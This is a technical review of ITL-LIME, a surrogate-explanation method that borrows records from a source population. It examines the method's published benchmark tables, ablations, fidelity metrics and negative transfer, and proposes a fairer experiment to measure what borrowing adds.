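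Setting patients aside for testing also leaves fewer for the fit. The clinic could instead leave out one neighbour at a time, refit both surrogates and test them on that neighbour, so that every neighbour is used for both fitting and testing. This takes little computation for a linear regression but much more for ITL-LIME, which trains a new encoder for each set of records.

The clinic could add mainlanders to the test set and weight the errors on them by the density ratio, a technique called importance-weighted cross-validation. But Kimura and Hino cite experiments from 2016 in which such weighted estimates were consistently too low. Testing on mainlanders would also favour the surrogate fitted to them.

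The clinic could also pool the results from many patients' explanations and decide once whether to borrow source data. This would reduce the effect of chance, but borrowing that helps on average may still make some patients' explanations worse.

The check can also reject useful records. The clinic would discard the record of the mainlander who separated two features that were equal for every islander, because including it would not reduce the error on islanders. A few artificial test patients, with one feature changed at a time, would reveal the difference if the changes were small enough to be realistic.

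Patients with few island neighbours have the most to gain from borrowing, but the check is also least reliable for them. For these patients, the clinic could show the doctor both sets of coefficients and warn against relying on any coefficient whose sign or size differs much between the two.

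## Whether borrowing has been shown to improve explanations

No published study appears to have run the check just described, which tests the same explanation method on the same target patients with and without borrowed records. The closest evidence comes from ITL-LIME, which Raza and colleagues compared with six methods that use no source data. They then removed ITL-LIME's source data to see how much fidelity it lost.

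They used the diabetes records and the 16-feature student depression survey described earlier. The four target sets came from the Virgin Islands, Guam, eastern India and southern India, and each had between 523 and 763 people. They trained a support vector machine and a neural network with four hidden layers on each target set, for eight settings in all. In each setting, they explained the predictions for 40 randomly chosen people and averaged the scores.

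The six rival methods are LIME, BayLIME, S-LIME, ALIME, DLIME and US-LIME. US-LIME generates points close to both the explained instance and the boundary where the predicted class changes. DLIME is the most useful comparison because, like ITL-LIME, it fits its surrogates to real records, but it takes them all from the target. Each cell below gives the scores for LIME, DLIME and ITL-LIME, in that order. Higher is better in every column except the last.

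| Target set and model | F1 | AUC | Stability (Jaccard) | Robustness (Lipschitz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virgin Islands, support vector machine | 0.61 / 0.66 / 0.69 | 0.81 / 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 1 / 1 | 1.11 / 0.85 / 0.77 |
| Virgin Islands, network | 0.57 / 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 1 / 1 | 1.06 / 0.92 / 0.79 |
| Guam, support vector machine | 0.58 / 0.65 / 0.70 | 0.80 / 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.80 / 1 / 1 | 1.28 / 0.90 / 0.82 |
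| Guam, network | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.80 / 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.79 / 1 / 1 | 1.19 / 0.89 / 0.82 |
| Eastern students, support vector machine | 0.74 / 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.87 / 1 / 1 | 0.88 / 0.84 / 0.82 |
| Eastern students, network | 0.75 / 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 1 / 1 | 1.01 / 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Southern students, support vector machine | 0.81 / 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.81 / 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.92 / 1 / 1 | 0.96 / 0.75 / 0.71 |
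| Southern students, network | 0.77 / 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.84 / 0.90 | 0.86 / 1 / 1 | 0.99 / 0.80 / 0.75 |

ITL-LIME had a higher F1 and AUC than all six other methods in every setting. On average, its F1 was 0.111 above LIME's but only 0.042 above DLIME's, so DLIME achieved about three fifths of the improvement over LIME without any source data. ITL-LIME's lead over the next-best method in each setting ranged from 0.009 to 0.060.

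Some of these leads are small enough to be due to chance. For the network on Guam, Raza and colleagues give ITL-LIME's F1 as 0.6615 ± 0.0750. If 0.0750 is the standard deviation over the 40 patients, the standard error of the mean is about 0.012, larger than ITL-LIME's 0.009 lead over BayLIME. A test on the patient-by-patient differences might still show that the two methods differ, but Raza and colleagues don't report one. ITL-LIME's lead in all eight settings is harder to attribute to chance, even though the settings come in pairs that share the same people.

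### Taking the source data away

The direct evidence about borrowing comes from two ablations, tests that remove one component of a method at a time. In one, Raza and colleagues replaced the encoder's weights with LIME's default weights. In the other, they kept the encoder but removed the source data. They ran these tests for Guam and for the eastern students. The last column of F1 scores shows DLIME's result from the main experiment for comparison.

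| Target set and model | Full ITL-LIME | No encoder weights | No source data | DLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guam, support vector machine | 0.6961 | 0.6690 | 0.6416 | 0.6478 |
| Guam, network | 0.6615 | 0.6268 | 0.5891 | 0.6343 |
| Eastern students, support vector machine | 0.8809 | 0.8454 | 0.8109 | 0.8204 |
| Eastern students, network | 0.8963 | 0.8247 | 0.8076 | 0.8212 |

Removing the source data reduced performance more than removing the encoder's weights in all four settings, and Raza and colleagues take this as evidence that borrowing helps. But the version without source data also scored below DLIME in every setting, on both F1 and AUC. It is a weak target-only baseline, so comparing against it overstates the benefit of borrowing. For the network on Guam, the source data seems to add 0.072 to F1 compared with the ablated version, but 0.027 compared with DLIME. Averaged over the four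 settings, the gains are 0.071 and 0.053.

The ablated version may be weak because it had fewer records, not just because it lacked source data. Source records make up at least half of the neighbourhood at the recommended ratios, and Raza and colleagues don't say whether they replaced these records with more target neighbours. If they didn't, the surrogate and the encoder each had at most half as many records to learn from. A fairer ablation would train the encoder on the same records in both versions and replace the source records in the neighbourhood with the next-nearest target records.

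DLIME is also an imperfect stand-in, because its clusters were very coarse in Zafar and Khan's tests. A method that used the nearest target records might beat it, which would further reduce the benefit of borrowing.

The ablations also suggest that the two components depend on each other. With LIME's default weights, borrowing beat DLIME by only 0.011 on F1 and not at all on AUC. The encoder without borrowing did worse than DLIME. Only the combination was clearly better. One would expect roughly this pattern if many of the borrowed records match poorly and the weights have to discount them, as in the earlier examples of distant points that dominate a fit. This is still a guess, since the experiments include no version that lacks both components.

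### Settings that make the advantage disappear

Raza and colleagues also varied the number of source clusters and the ratio of source records to target neighbours, using the network for the eastern students. Their results look more fragile when set beside the scores of the rival methods on the same task:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| ITL-LIME, main result (15 clusters) | 0.8963 |
| ALIME, the best rival | 0.8366 |
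| ITL-LIME, ratio of 1:0.5 | 0.8257 |
| DLIME | 0.8212 |
| ITL-LIME, 11 clusters | 0.8179 |
| ITL-LIME without source data | 0.8076 |
| ITL-LIME, 21 clusters | 0.7694 |
| LIME | 0.7509 |
| ITL-LIME, 25 clusters | 0.7474 |
| ITL-LIME, ratio of 1:1.5 | 0.7084 |

The ITL-LIME paper describes fidelity as consistently high between 11 and 15 clusters, but at 11 clusters ITL-LIME scored below four of the six methods it was compared with. At 25 clusters it was no better than ordinary LIME. The paper also recommends three ratios, and at one of them, 1:0.5, ITL-LIME scored below three of the six methods.

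The surrogate compared better with its rivals on AUC, scoring 0.8967 at 11 clusters and 0.8942 at a ratio of 1:0.5, while no rival exceeded 0.8667. In those two cases it still ranked inputs well, but more of its predictions fell on the wrong side of the cut-off. At a ratio of 1:1.5, its AUC also dropped, to 0.8147.

With 21 and 25 clusters, ITL-LIME's F1 was 0.038 and 0.060 lower, respectively, than without any source data. This is the clearest sign of negative transfer in the published results, and Raza and colleagues don't remark on it. The evidence comes from one target set and one model, and a difference in neighbourhood size may also affect the comparison.

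They attribute the decline to having too many small clusters, which affects the relevance of the borrowed records. This is odd, because students in a smaller cluster should usually be more alike. The number of records seems a more likely cause. With 25 clusters, each would contain an average of 458 western students, compared with 763 with 15 clusters. At a fixed ratio, the number of eastern neighbours also shrinks, so the encoder has less data to learn from. Chance may also contribute, because a different random start could produce quite different clusters.

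For the ratio, they suggest that a large target neighbourhood stops being local when the dataset is small. That is plausible, since such a neighbourhood would take up much of the dataset. It also fits the ablation, in which a neighbourhood made up entirely of eastern students scored 0.8076, well above the 0.7084 at a ratio of 1:1.5. If the ablated version used fewer and closer students, the harm came from the neighbourhood's breadth rather than the students' origin.

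The number of clusters, 15, came from a silhouette analysis of the source records alone, so it can't be tuned to the fidelity scores. The ratio came from "experimental trials". If those trials used the same 40 people as the final results, the main scores are the best of several attempts, while the rival methods may have had only one.

### Which inputs produced the fidelity scores

Raza and colleagues average their test scores over the 40 surrogates. An AUC needs at least one input from each class, so they must have tested each surrogate on several inputs, not just on the person it explained. They don't say which inputs they used.

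The ITL-LIME paper may have tested every method on the same held-out target records, which would be fair. Or it may have scored each surrogate on its own neighbourhood, as in one of ALIME's fidelity tests. The scores would then not be comparable, because LIME would be tested on artificial copies, DLIME on real target records and ITL-LIME largely on source records.

The earlier $x^2$ example shows how misleading that could be. The surrogate with the doubled slope accounts for 99% of the variation in the model's outputs over all six points, but none of the variation over the three target points.

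The same can happen with F1. Suppose the island's network classifies four of 20 islanders as diabetic, and the surrogate finds three of them but wrongly flags three other islanders. Its F1 is 0.60. If we add 20 mainlanders, ten of them classified as diabetic, and all 20 are so far from the boundary that the surrogate gets every one right, F1 rises to 0.87, although the surrogate is no better for islanders.

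Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, avoid this problem by choosing the test region separately from the surrogate. They draw fresh points evenly from a ball around the explained instance and use them only for scoring:

$$\mathrm{LocalFid}(x,g)=\mathrm{Acc}_{z\in B_r(x)}\bigl(f(z),g(z)\bigr),$$

where $B_r(x)$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and $\mathrm{Acc}$ is a measure of accuracy such as AUC. On the two-moons toy dataset, LIME scored much worse in small balls than in large ones, because its surrogates followed the overall shape of the model and missed the nearby boundary. A broad test set therefore favours a broad surrogate. *GLIME* includes a related finding, that the best way to draw samples depends on the radius within which the user wants the explanation to hold.

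Laugel and colleagues also obtained large gains without borrowing. Their method finds the nearest point at which the target model changes its answer, then generates samples around that point instead of around the explained instance. In small balls on four real datasets, it scored 0.10 to 0.18 higher than LIME, while ITL-LIME's AUC was 0.09 to 0.16 higher than LIME's. The datasets and tests differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods, but they do show that a method can beat default LIME by this much without using any real records. Shrestha and colleagues' results with closer sampling also support this. ITL-LIME wasn't tested against either method.

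Even with a fixed test set, the choice of measure can reverse a ranking of explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this for three common measures, any two of which can disagree about which of two explanations of the same prediction is more faithful. The paper breaks a measure down into the inputs it compares, what it counts as agreement and how it combines the results, and argues that each choice must be justified by the explanation's purpose. For a doctor with an island patient, that favours tests on plausible islanders and a measure that is sensitive to the coefficients.

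F1 and AUC measure only the surrogate's predictions, but work on language models gives a reason to check its coefficients too. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that pairs of models agreed closely on their predictions but much less on which parts of the input mattered, and it recommends reporting both kinds of agreement. ITL-LIME includes no test of the coefficients, such as comparing them with the slopes of a target model whose true slopes are known.

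### Stability, robustness and real diagnoses

ITL-LIME's perfect stability doesn't count in favour of borrowing, because DLIME's was perfect too. DLIME's repeated runs have to agree. ITL-LIME's could differ, but Raza and colleagues don't say whether they fixed its random choices between runs. If they did, a perfect score was guaranteed. If they didn't, it would be impressive that each of the 320 explanations kept the same top three features across all five runs.

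A harder test for methods like these is to compare the top features for one person with those for slightly different people, and a deterministic method can fail it. *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression* (2024) defines a Jaccard score of this kind, averaged over a neighbourhood of the explained instance.

The robustness scores come closer to such a test, and ITL-LIME beat DLIME on them in all eight settings, with an average of 0.78 against 0.85. Part of this advantage may come from the design, which makes explanations steadier whether or not they are right. Adding a little noise to a patient's record will rarely change which mainland medoid is nearest, so the surrogate keeps the same borrowed records, and only the weights and a few target neighbours change.

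Raza and colleagues also compared the surrogates' predictions with people's real outcomes, and ITL-LIME again performed best in every setting. For the Virgin Islands support vector machine, its F1 against real diagnoses was 0.51, compared with 0.47 for DLIME and 0.42 for LIME. The researchers attribute this to real records reflecting the target model's behaviour more closely.

However, agreement with outcomes is poor evidence of agreement with a model. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to it. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's outputs but only 67% of the variation in real costs. The network accounted for 87% of the variation in real costs, and an ordinary linear regression trained directly on those costs accounted for 78%. In the house-price test described earlier, the surrogate was equally faithful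 to the network for middle-income and high-income areas, but its typical error on real prices was 38% larger than the network's in middle-income areas and 9% smaller in high-income areas.

Borrowed records could have a similar effect. If the island's network has learned a few odd rules from its small training set, a surrogate fitted across many mainlanders may smooth them out. The surrogate would then match the actual diagnoses more closely, but it would be less faithful to the network's predictions.

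### What nobody has tested yet

Both sources were sensible choices, since each came from the same country or territory as its target and had the same columns. Raza and colleagues didn't try a deliberately bad source or vary how much the source differed from the target. They describe the distributions as distinct but don't measure the distance between them. The results therefore can't show how much covariate shift the method tolerates. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, corrupted their source images step by step when they studied negative transfer in predictors.

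Running time is also unmeasured, and it could be long. If each run trains a new encoder, the stability test alone required training 1,600 encoders (40 people × 5 runs × 8 settings).

No independent replication appears to exist as of December 2026, although the code is public. TransLIME, the later method from Raza and colleagues, transfers explanations instead of records, so its reported gains are evidence about a different kind of borrowing.

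### An experiment that would measure the gap

The main obstacle is the size of the test set. The data include 523 patients from Guam, too few to train a model, supply neighbours and still leave many test patients close to each explained instance. The experiment proposed here, which is not a published design, avoids this problem by using a large population as the target and treating it as if it were small.

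Suppose the researchers take one large state as the target and the other states as the source. They train the target model on 300 of the state's patients and use only those 300 as target neighbours. They hold out the state's remaining patients, perhaps thousands. For each explained instance, the test set $Q$ consists of the held-out patients within a fixed distance of it, labelled by the target model. As in the test by Laugel and colleagues, the explanation method does not affect $Q$.

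They then fit several surrogates for each patient. All use the same distance, kernel and cap on features, and if there is an encoder, the researchers train it once and use it throughout. Only the added records differ:

| Records added to the target neighbours | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| None | The baseline for the negative transfer gap |
| Source records | Measures the gap itself |
| As many extra target records, taken from a separate part of the reserve | Shows what more records would do without any shift |
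| As many artificial points near the patient | Shows whether real records are needed |
| Source records with each column shuffled separately | Shows whether realistic combinations of features matter |

If $I_0$, $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the infidelities on $Q$ with nothing added, with source records and with extra target records, the gap splits into two parts:

$$I_S-I_0=(I_T-I_0)+(I_S-I_T).$$

The first part is the effect of having more real records, which should usually reduce infidelity. The second is the harm from taking those records from another population. ITL-LIME's published results combine the two effects. If the artificial points worked as well as the source records, the clinic would have little reason to ask a mainland agency for data.

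The researchers could vary the shift by resampling the source with a smaller share of older patients each time and repeating the comparison. Children's records would be a good deliberate mismatch for a model trained on adults, though the source can't be completely unrelated because the target model needs the same columns.

At least one target model should be a formula with known slopes, so researchers can check the coefficients directly. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) calls a test on a transparent model a "White Box Check". This check would catch the case in which two features rise together throughout $Q$ and researchers can't tell from the predictions which one the model uses.

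Forty patients would probably be too few to reliably detect some of the reported differences. Suppose the difference in F1 between two methods varies from patient to patient with a standard deviation of 0.075, about the spread reported for ITL-LIME on Guam. With 40 patients, the true difference would have to be at least 0.033 for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. ITL-LIME's lead over DLIME was smaller than that in three of the eight settings. Detecting a difference of 0.015, like the one for the network on the Virgin Islands, would take about 200 patients.

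The researchers should also report the gap for each patient as well as the average. If borrowing slightly improved the explanations for 80% of patients and badly distorted them for the rest, the average could still look good, and the patients harmed might well be the unusual ones the clinic wanted help with.
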